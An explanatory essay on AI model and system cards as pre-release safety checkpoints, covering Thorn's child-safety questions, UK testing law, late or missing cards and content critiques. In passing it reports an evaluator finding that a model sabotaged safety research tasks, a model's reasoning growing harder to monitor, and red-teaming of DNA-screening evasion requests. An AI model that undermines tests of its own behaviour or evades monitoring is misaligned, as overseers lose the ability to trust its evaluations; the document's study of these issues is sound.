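# Safety documentation before AI model releases, open and closed

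## What model documentation is and when in a release it is written

AI developers often publish a document with each new model that explains what the model is for, how they tested it, where it performs badly and what safeguards they have added. A model card is a short document of this kind about a single trained model. A system card is longer and also covers the safeguards and the product around the model. California and the European Union now require safety reports from developers of the most capable models. The term "safety documentation" includes all of these documents.

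Some child-safety groups, companies and lawmakers want model documentation to serve as a pre-release checkpoint as well as a source of information. A checkpoint is a step that a developer must complete before launch and whose result can delay, change or stop the launch. Documentation can serve that purpose only if having to write down safety measures before launch changes what a developer launches. That depends partly on what the documents contain and partly on when, in the weeks around a release, they are written.

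### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model. They were responding to repeated findings that commercial systems worked worse for some people than for others. The researcher Joy Buolamwini, for instance, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. Such errors came to light only after companies had begun using the software, because the documentation, if there was any, gave little idea of how well a model worked or for whom.

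The proposed card has nine parts. The first two describe the model (who built it, when, which version, under what licence) and say which uses the developer intends and which it considers out of scope. The next four cover factors that might affect performance (such as a person's age or the lighting in a photograph), the metrics, the test data and the training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might be unable to disclose much about the training data. The seventh part gives results for each group and for combinations of groups, and the last two cover ethical considerations and any remaining caveats.

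Model cards were intended for engineers choosing between models, software developers building on them, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. Nearly all of these readers encounter a model after its developer has decided to release it.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card is meant for a model that has already passed a careful review, which found that the expected benefits of its use or release outweigh the risks. The review decides whether the model goes ahead, and the card comes afterward. Even their prompt about safeguards is in the past tense: which mitigations did the developer use? They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards strictly enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also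 recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

One of their two worked examples, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, hints at a larger role for cards. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers had made the results more even by version 5. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that making cards a standard part of launches might help teams catch such biases earlier, but they did not test this.

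### From model card to system card

A card that covers only the model leaves out much of what determines whether anyone is harmed, such as the filters that block certain requests and the people who have access. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis and wheels to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, under the name "system-level transparency". Meta argued that risk arises along the whole chain from data to model to product.

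Meta's system cards, 22 of them by 2025, mostly explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for long reports on their most capable models, which cover tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. Microsoft publishes comparable material as "Transparency Notes", and Google mostly uses the name "model cards". A document's name is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and so are its section headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone.

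Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. Their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves, are identical. Fable is available to general users and blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

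The card opens with a summary and an introduction on training data and outside testing. It then covers Anthropic's safety framework, the company's published rules on which test results call for which safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. On that basis, Anthropic kept the biological safeguards of the previous Fable model. This part also covers the automation of AI research and the risk from the model's own misbehaviour, a risk Anthropic now rates "low" rather than "very low". A separate part on cybersecurity reports what the model can do and how well the safeguards hold up under attack.

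The fourth part deals with harmful requests from ordinary users. It covers child safety in about two pages, along with suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias and elections. The following parts cover the model's conduct as an agent that writes code or operates a computer, its honesty and obedience to instructions (about fifty pages), its possible welfare, and its capabilities, with about forty pages of benchmark results. The document ends with an appendix.

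Anthropic also reports in the card that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's recent models had. It says that safety instructions in its own chat product improved the results, and it launched the model. Readers cannot tell from the result alone whether anyone considered holding the model back because of it.

Two pages on child safety is more than many developers publish. Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, relying on what a web search found. Each model could earn up to four points for child-safety evaluations, and together they lost 116 of the 200 available points. The scores measure what developers disclosed, and some may have run tests without reporting them.

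### The stages of a release

A release has roughly six stages: training, testing, adding safeguards, internal approval, launch and later updates. A developer can write documentation at any stage, but the later they write it, the less it can affect.

During training, the developer can record where the data came from and what it filtered out. Problems found at this stage are easier to fix than those found later, which may require retraining the model. This is also the stage for removing child sexual abuse material from the training data.

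Testing and safeguard work overlap in practice, as they did before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One finding concerned requests for help evading the screening that catches dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse these requests and also used separate classifiers to block them. With the classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every one. SecureBio received new launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the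 launch.

The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection behind one that was already working. Still, the developer changed the model because of a written finding it received 18 days before launch. That finding was in an evaluator's interim report, which came before the public system card.

At internal approval, the developer decides whether, when, to whom and in what form to release the model. Anthropic says that input from outside testers contributes to its launch decisions. Test scores alone seldom determine the decision, however. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's November models, describes the company's rulings on risk thresholds as judgment calls made after gathering a good deal of data. Mowshowitz thinks most of these calls turn out well, but disputes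 one about AI that speeds up AI research and asks what score would have triggered the higher threshold in biology.

If a document is complete before approval, the people deciding on the release can read it while they can still wait, add safeguards or release to fewer users. If an answer in it is "we have not tested this", someone with the power to stop the release can see it. After launch, the same answer may still lead to a fix, but users have already had the model, and the company now has customers who would notice a withdrawal. Finishing the document early makes no difference if no approver reads it or if no answer in it can delay the launch.

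Outsiders usually see only the publication date. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day of the launch. The card includes an account of the models' use inside the company, an assessment of dangerous capabilities and a description of safeguards, all of which OpenAI must have started earlier. Outsiders cannot tell from the date whether the people who approved the launch had read a draft or had seen only the underlying results.

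Companies sometimes release a model before publishing its documentation. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but had not published a model card for it by April 9. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The tests may well have influenced the launch, but nobody outside the company had a report to read beforehand.

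Developers keep changing models after launch, but they update the documentation inconsistently. Anthropic added a change log to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within two days, mostly to correct labels and wording. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to improve its responses to people in distress, but didn't publish the test results until October 27, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It also documented a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, by adding to an earlier model's card, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Mamirov and colleagues concluded that developers across the field rarely update a model's documentation, even after major changes to the model.

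### Closed and open-weight models

How much a late document matters depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Users reach a closed model, such as Claude or GPT-6.2, only through a service that its developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as files that anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines.

The developer of a closed model can keep correcting it by retraining it, tightening a filter or cutting off a user. It can also give different people different safeguards, as Anthropic continued to do for its newest models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), or withdraw the model. Access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ended on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. Their system card, dated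 three days earlier, stayed online. Gangwar (2026) also mentions the withdrawal in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, a report on the launch of the newer versions.

None of these remedies affects weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can delete the files from its own page and post a corrected version, and a model host such as Hugging Face can remove a listing, but the downloaded copies still work. Safeguards are also weaker for these copies, because the classifiers used with a hosted model work only if the person running the copy installs them, and further training can remove the model's own refusals.

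According to SecureBio's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every screening-evasion request with production safeguards, while the early version without the classifiers refused about one in fifty. OpenAI was preparing a closed service, so another barrier protected against that weakness and the company had time to fix it. If OpenAI had released the same version for download, users could have run it with no other barrier, and a corrected version would not have changed the copies they already had. The developer of an open-weight model controls every copy only until it releases the model. A safety document finished after that can warn careful users, but it cannot help the developer restrain careless or malicious ones.

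### The promises to publish

Leading developers first promised safety reports voluntarily. At the White House in July 2023, Google and several other companies pledged to publish one for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. As Nolan and Kahn quote the pledge, the reports should cover safety evaluations, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out safety evaluations, except where the public benefit would not justify the added risk or the loss of commercial secrets. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks.

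The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote covers a report's contents and exceptions but sets no deadline. That helps explain why critics thought Google had broken a promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google considered the report still on its way. California's SB 53 is stricter, requiring a report before or at the time of deployment. The EU also has its own documentation rules.

People who study or campaign for these documents disagree about what the documents achieve. Some think that answering safety questions before launch, such as those from the child-safety organisation Thorn, makes developers notice problems and fix them in time. Others think the documents merely record launch decisions that developers have already made on other grounds. A third group thinks the benefit comes from publication, because customers, researchers, regulators and courts can hold a company to the safety claims it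 has put on record.

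## The case that answering safety questions before launch makes developers stop and fix problems

The most detailed argument that safety questions can change a launch comes from child protection. In July 2023, Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to defend children from sexual abuse, and the organisation All Tech Is Human convened a working group of AI companies, according to *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, their comment to the US standards agency NIST. The group's work led to Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a white paper co-written with seven companies, including the image-model developer Stability AI and the model hosts Civitai and Hugging Face. Polgar (2024), in *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*, lists ten companies in the resulting alliance, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

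The white paper is about the use of generative AI to harm children, above all by making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Offenders make these images with widely shared models whose developers did little to clean the training data. Some of the images depict real children, including past victims of abuse. Even images of invented children take time from investigators trying to find a child in danger. Thorn and All Tech Is Human compare this with the early internet, whose builders thought about security from the start, while harm to children entered the wider debate only in the 1990s. Companies have been catching up ever since. The two groups want AI developers to address these harms while they build a model, instead of adding protections after the damage.

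They make 23 recommendations. The last one for the deployment stage is to add questions about child safety to the model card template. They expect the new section to be a "stopping point" where developers can improve a model before releasing it. The recommendation applies to developers and model hosts, and to both open and closed models.

The argument is that a company cannot state which checks it ran on its training data without asking the people who assembled the data. If they ran none, the company finds out while it can still run them. Thorn and All Tech Is Human add that offenders will probe a model after release whether or not its developer did so first. They also expect the safety section to make such checks normal. A company that puts the questions in its template will have to answer them again for its next model, and engineers who know this can clean the data before training begins.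 This benefit would not show up as a delayed launch, because the problem would be fixed before anyone set a launch date. The case is strongest for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall.

### The nine questions

Three of the nine suggested questions concern data. First, the developer states whether the training data, the test data or the model's output contain CSAM, grooming or extortion text, or other material that sexualises children. This is the only question that comes with an instruction, which is to remove and report any such material. US federal law requires some online services to preserve and report CSAM, and the paper advises companies to ask a lawyer whether they are among them. Second, the developer of an open model says whether its data mix adult and child imagery and, if so, why. The concern is that an image model trained on both pornography and images of children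 can combine what it learned from each, so it may be able to produce abuse images even if its data contained none. Third, the developer describes how it checked the data for abuse material and links to the tools it used.

A developer who first reads these questions in launch week may have to choose between retraining the model and admitting to a known fault.

The next question is about provenance marks, such as invisible watermarks, that identify a picture as the model's work. A watermark helps police and hotlines work out sooner whether a picture shows a real child who needs rescuing, though it does not prevent anyone from making abuse images. The developer then says whether the model has a built-in detection layer or safety filter.

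To answer the two questions about capability, the developer describes what the model can produce and says whether it is incapable of producing AI-generated CSAM and related material, with supporting links.

The remaining questions are whether the model has been red-teamed and whether it has had a safety assessment. Thorn and All Tech Is Human describe red teaming as a search for weaknesses throughout development, and a safety assessment as a check on whether the model meets criteria set in advance. A team could red-team a model thoroughly, find faults and still have no rule for deciding whether they were bad enough to hold back the launch.

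### How a host decides

The white paper provides such a rule for image and video models. It sorts them by their ability to generate CSAM and sets a consequence for each category.

| Category | What the model can do | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot generate CSAM | May offer the model |
| 2a | Can generate it when a user explicitly asks | Waits for mitigations, or offers the model only as a hosted service |
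| 2b | Can generate it inadvertently, without an explicit request | Waits for mitigations, or offers the model only as a hosted service |
| 2c | Generates it by design, because someone optimised the model for that purpose | Refuses the model |

A developer that hosts its own models first assesses the new one. If the model falls into category 2a or 2b, the developer keeps it off the platform until it has reduced the risk, for instance by retraining the model or editing out the ability. If neither is practical, the developer may still run the model as a hosted service, where it can screen users' requests and nobody can download the weights.

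Hosts of other people's models, such as Hugging Face and Civitai, should also assess each model themselves where they can. Where they cannot, Thorn and All Tech Is Human say hosts should require a completed child-safety section before listing the model. The host's staff compare the answers with its child-safety policies, judge whether the model likely belongs in 2a or 2b, and then list it or send it back for mitigations. The same procedure covers models already on the platform, and the host takes down a 2a or 2b model until the developer has dealt with the problem.

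Under this rule the child-safety section is a genuine pre-release checkpoint, because the host can withhold the listing over the developer's answers.

The nine questions cover text and audio as well as pictures, but no category covers a text model that writes grooming messages, so a host would have to fall back on its own policies. Category 1 is also hard to establish, because showing that no user will ever produce illegal material with a model is much harder than showing that the model produced some in a test. Thorn offers a test set for recognising category 2 models, but warns that it gives no assurance that a model belongs in category 1.

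### An invented example

Suppose a small studio has trained an image model for book illustrators on pictures from the web and plans to publish the weights on a third-party host on March 1. The host can't test models for this kind of output, so it sends the studio the nine questions.

The studio's engineers scan their data for the first time, comparing it with a list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and find no matches. But they discover that the data contain both pornography and a great many pictures of children. They had collected everything they could, and nobody had chosen to combine the two. The studio reports this in its answers. It also says that the files have no watermark or filter, that it did no red teaming because its lawyer advised against it, and that it cannot claim the model is incapable of producing CSAM.

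The host's reviewer has seen no images from the model but concludes that it probably belongs in category 2a, based on the mixed data and the missing filter. The reviewer declines to list it until the studio has dealt with the problem. The studio decides to retrain the model without the pornography, which will take until June. Meanwhile, it offers the March version through its own website, where it screens every request and every picture. Because the studio is now hosting the model, the white paper also recommends that it do its own assessment before opening the site.

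On March 1 the studio launches a hosted service instead of releasing downloadable weights, and in June it publishes the weights of a different model. The questions reveal the mixed data, and a conscientious studio might retrain for that reason alone, but it is the host's refusal that keeps the March weights from circulating.

If the studio had posted the files on its own website, nobody could have refused them. It could have given the same honest answers, added that retraining was too expensive, and released the weights on March 1 with a complete card.

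### What the section can do without a gatekeeper

Thorn and All Tech Is Human seem to see this difference. They describe both the card section and the hosting rule as a stopping point, but they expect the card section's impact to be "incremental", which they define as a positive step, and the hosting rule's to be "significant", or game-changing. They say the hosting rule also makes it harder for offenders to obtain models whose developers never tried to reduce the risk. These ratings are their own estimates. The white paper contains no trial of the questions and no case in which answering them delayed a release, so evidence that forms change behaviour has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments on forms and checklists.

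The low rating may understate the section's value in one respect. The paper lists automated testing of uploaded models as a future opportunity, because the technology and coordination it needs are immature or beyond the reach of smaller organisations. Until hosts can test at that scale, many of their decisions will rely on what developers write. The measure rated "significant" therefore depends on the one rated "incremental", especially on platforms where anyone can upload a model.

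The wording of the questions is a more serious weakness, because a developer that lacks a provenance mark, a filter, red teaming or a safety assessment may say so and give any reason, even "We ran out of time." The form sets no minimum standard, and apart from removing and reporting abuse material, developers need not do anything in response to their answers. The principles at the front of the white paper ask developers only to "endeavor" to provide a child-safety section.

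This leniency can reasonably be defended, because a small developer may have good reasons for lacking a particular safeguard, and penalising every "no" would encourage false answers. But the defence works only if someone is willing to delay a popular model's release because of an honest "no". When a developer publishes its own model, that person is a colleague who may want the launch as much as everyone else.

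The white paper also does not provide for anyone to check the answers. Several questions call for links to documentation, which would let a diligent reader catch a careless or empty claim, but a developer could still report one employee's afternoon of trying the model as red teaming. Thorn's own follow-up, the *Three-Month Report Card* (2024) on the progress of Civitai and the AI company Metaphysic, also relied on what the companies said about themselves. The white paper mentions third-party audits only as a further opportunity. In a later checklist for developers, Thorn (2026) recommends independent safety audits and published evaluations alongside documentation of the training data.

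Someone who has built a category 2c model will not disclose it on a form. For these models, Thorn and All Tech Is Human instead recommend that hosts, social platforms and search engines compare files with the digital fingerprints of known 2c models and remove any that match. This method catches only exact copies of models already identified. The questions are therefore best suited to developers who would rather not cause harm but haven't looked closely enough, like the studio in the example. The white paper gives some reason to think this group matters, since offenders work largely with general models that other people made and shared.

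It is harder to judge how often a host would have to refuse a model. Many general image models can probably produce abuse images if a user is determined enough, which would put them in category 2a. If hosts applied the rule strictly, users could not download these models until their developers had altered them. The paper acknowledges that cleaning the training data too aggressively can make a model worse at harmless tasks. A host that wants to keep its most popular models will be tempted to read the answers generously.

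### When the test itself may be illegal

The most direct way to answer the questions about capability and red teaming is to try to generate CSAM with the model, which may be a crime. A better form could not solve this problem. Thorn and All Tech Is Human acknowledge that such attempts may break local law and tell developers to consult a lawyer. They maintain that developers can still test within legal limits, and suggest two indirect approaches.

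In the first approach, testers check separately whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce realistic pictures of children. If it does both well and is good at combining ideas, they treat it as probably able to produce CSAM. The paper describes the science of how models combine ideas as unsettled, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish that the model can produce CSAM. In the second approach, testers connect the model directly to a classifier trained to recognise CSAM, and they see only a score, never an image. This is closer to a direct test, but it requires a classifier that works well on AI-generated images.

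The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that existing law either blocked companies from testing whether a model can produce CSAM or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or confirm that a fix had worked. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise reported that most companies had relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

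This undermines the stopping point where it should be most useful. A British developer can fully answer the questions about data, provenance and filters, but when asked about red teaming, it may have to say that the law prevented it. An approver learns nothing about the model from that answer. The written finding that led OpenAI to repair GPT-6.2 Astra before launch came from testers who could send the model requests it was supposed to refuse, but testers may not be free to do the same for CSAM.

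Under the UK government's plan, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks abuse images online, to act as testers, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. These testers could examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The minister Lord Hanson of Flint presented the plan to the House of Lords as a legal defence for authorised persons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025).

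Parliament has since passed the law, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026, according to the UK government's page on the Act. The Act lets the minister permit organisations to hold illegal image generators for purposes such as testing what they can do, according to the UK government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material (2026). It does not itself give developers that permission.

Under the process in the Home Office memorandum, the minister first drafts regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The minister can then authorise particular organisations and attach conditions without a further vote. The regulations may let the minister suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees, and punish a breach of the conditions with a fine. The defence can also extend to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. AISI expects the government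 to authorise only a few organisations, and is to help the Home Office consult on the conditions. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts will oversee the security of the tests and the welfare of the researchers, who could find the work distressing. A developer that tests without authorisation still runs the legal risk that the Home Office described.

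The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence that closely matches category 2c. It covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or service designed to create sexual abuse images of children, and carries up to five years in prison. The government says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models to do this and will not criminalise ordinary AI developers. Category 2a and 2b models are therefore still left to the voluntary hosting rule. The government's online copy of the Act from August 2026 still listed the offence as not in force. The Act lets the minister decide when it takes effect in England and Wales.

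Once the offence applies, it could give hosts a stronger reason to act on what developers tell them. A host will not be liable for storing a user's file if it did not know the file was an illegal generator and removed it promptly after finding out. A host that had read a model card revealing the model's purpose would struggle to claim it did not know. Few people who build such models will disclose that purpose, but a host that collects developers' answers would be unwise not to read them.

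The testing scheme is also voluntary. The NSPCC, a British child-protection charity, supports it but wants the tests to be mandatory, according to The Decoder. Authorisation would remove one honest reason for answering "no" to the question about red teaming, but a developer that prefers not to test could still write "no", explain why and launch.

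## The case that the documents record launch decisions already made

For most leading models, only people who work for the company that wrote the safety document can refuse a launch. Critics of model documentation base their argument on this.

The developer decides which of its models need a safety document, chooses the tests, decides which results would be too dangerous, writes up the findings and sets the launch date. If a finding is awkward, changing the test, the threshold or the wording is easier than changing the date. The argument is that the document therefore follows the decision to launch and sets it out in an orderly way. On this view, a thorough document may be a sign that the company was already careful, but writing it did not cause that care.

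### The developer's choices

Developers choose how to interpret test results as well as which tests to run. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) takes an example from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task in a capability test, nobody could be sure whether it was unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but European rules did not require OpenAI to present it as a choice.

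In the same card, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It launched the model anyway, relying on the model's good conduct as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further decline in monitorability. Martino Lena concedes that such decisions may be defensible, but objects that developers make dozens of them and that regulators have no list of where to look. This second example fits the critics' account well, because OpenAI documented the decline in a safety property and still launched the model. OpenAI's new limit could constrain a later launch, but OpenAI can change it.

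OpenAI revised its safety framework in the same week of April 2025 that it released the models o3 and o4-mini, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025) in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The company dropped "persuasion", a model's ability to manipulate people, from the risks it would assess before a release. It also said it would consider launching a higher-risk model if a competitor had already launched a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being open about its release policy, while others were alarmed by what it said. Elon Musk's company xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon broke it by releasing the model Grok Code Fast 1, as Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

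In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to incentives. A developer competes on speed and market position while judging whether its own model is too risky to release. They describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They also mention faults that government testers found and developers fixed before release, so they do not think every launch is decided in advance.

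A developer can also decide that a model needs no document. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model." OpenAI's own reasoning models did beat it on many benchmarks, but the company also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limit for release. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that limit.

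Google used a different label for Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling it a "preview". It promised a fuller report with the final version, while offering the preview widely to American college students. Google also said it would publish such reports "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, warned that this might leave out versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

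The most powerful version of a model may not have its own document either. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026), in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, judged Pro to be probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper model they had meant to test. The scores were surprisingly high, and they found no published safety results to compare them with.

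Readers then pointed out that Pro versions had lacked cards since at least o3-pro, and that Pro is probably the Thinking model plus software that runs it several times and picks the best answer. OpenAI appears to reason that a model safe enough to release is also safe inside such software. Mahajan and the co-author added a correction but kept their recommendations, partly because OpenAI had tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology, since the extra computation could raise the scores and the model was already close to a threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did the same for GPT-5.4. Mahajan and the co-author thought a catastrophe was highly unlikely, mainly because of the filters on OpenAI's service.

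### The timing record

In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) found no model card for Grok 4 about a week after its launch, although xAI had signed the Seoul commitments on transparency. The company, now part of SpaceX and trading as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for that model is dated July 14, six days after the launch. The news site Forkast reported in *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* that the next version also launched without a card.

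The table lists these launches alongside others, including several with a document on the day.

| Model | Launch | Safety document | Company's explanation for delay or absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks after launch | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Six-page card about three weeks later | The model was a "preview"; more would follow |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | "Not a frontier model" |
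| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | With the launch | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by July 17 | No reply to *Fortune* magazine |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | None of its own | Apparently, that the underlying model's card was enough |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | Same day | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | None of its own | As for GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Same day | |
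| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | None reported |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | None at launch, according to Forkast | None reported |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17, 2026 | Same day | |

The table cannot show how common late documents are, because reporters write about missing cards more often than about cards published on time. The entry for Grok 4.6 is also weaker than the rest, because Forkast called the model the second release in a row without a card, overlooking the card SpaceXAI had published late for Grok 4.5.

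When a company launches a model before finishing its card, the finished card cannot have been a condition of the launch, though the tests behind it may have been. Google said it had completed its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Bankston suggested that the card was late and thin either because Google had not finished testing or because it had adopted a policy of holding back results until the final version. Only the first explanation would mean that Google launched without knowing the risks.

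A card published on time is only weak evidence against the critics, because a company that had decided on a launch weeks earlier would also have its card ready on the day. The late cards are stronger evidence in the critics' favor.

### After California's law took effect

California's SB 53, which sets a deadline for safety reports, took effect in January 2026, but practice has changed little among the developers in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic published cards on launch day in 2026, but OpenAI had already done so for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's Pro versions lacked separate cards both before and after January.

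SpaceXAI changed its practice more. It launched Grok 4 without a card and without saying whether one was coming, but it published a detailed card for Grok 4.5 six days after launch. The law may have prompted this, but SpaceXAI has not said so, and anyone who wanted to read the card before using the model still had to wait. OpenAI, by contrast, had a card for GPT-5.6, which it opened to the public on July 9, as Park noted in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026).

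The law has also given outsiders a rule to cite. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denies the accusation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

SB 53 deals with only one of the critics' steps, the date. In an analysis of a draft of the bill, the California Assembly called it a "light-touch approach" that would not prescribe particular standards for the documents. Developers would have to explain what they do, but they would still choose the tests and thresholds.

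A legal duty does not guarantee publication either. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI had published one for Grok, but its section on removing illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material, the subject of the first question on Thorn's list.

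### What the cards contain

Critics also object to the cards' content. If developers write the cards to accompany a launch, one would expect good news near the front, bad news further back, and little that an outsider could check. The Norwegian research institute Simula looked for this pattern in the June 2026 Claude card, comparing it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

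Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results because they depend on Anthropic's internal test software, its own methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Safeguards also affected independent tests. The firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its benchmark tasks to an older model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Testers who relied on public access could not try Mythos 5.

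Simula criticises more sharply how the card presents one finding. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but in Simula's view "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

The card partly supports this. In its summary, Anthropic calls the model's behaviour "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and leaves out the sevenfold figure, and the section on the institute's tests begins on page 129. But Anthropic does report worse handling of self-harm in the summary, which Simula also counts among the quiet regressions, along with "room for improvement" on child safety. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or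 Google about test questions that had leaked into training data.

A card can also mislead by giving only half of a result. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates what a user could do after bypassing them, and testing with safeguards measures how well they work. A model that has dangerous knowledge but reliably refuses to share it may be safe as a closed service and unsafe as a download. If a model lacks that knowledge, weak refusals matter mainly because its successors may have the knowledge and refuse just as weakly.

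Few developers reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term, and did not report results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Meta summarized its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in one sentence. DeepSeek's model card for V3 contained no safety tests.

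To show what a reader misses, Bowen and colleagues gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. The questions touch on knowledge useful for weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them, so the scores approximate what a model knows. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A card with the knowledge scores alone would make the two look equally risky. With only 39 requests, the percentages are imprecise, and Bowen and colleagues do not present them as definitive.

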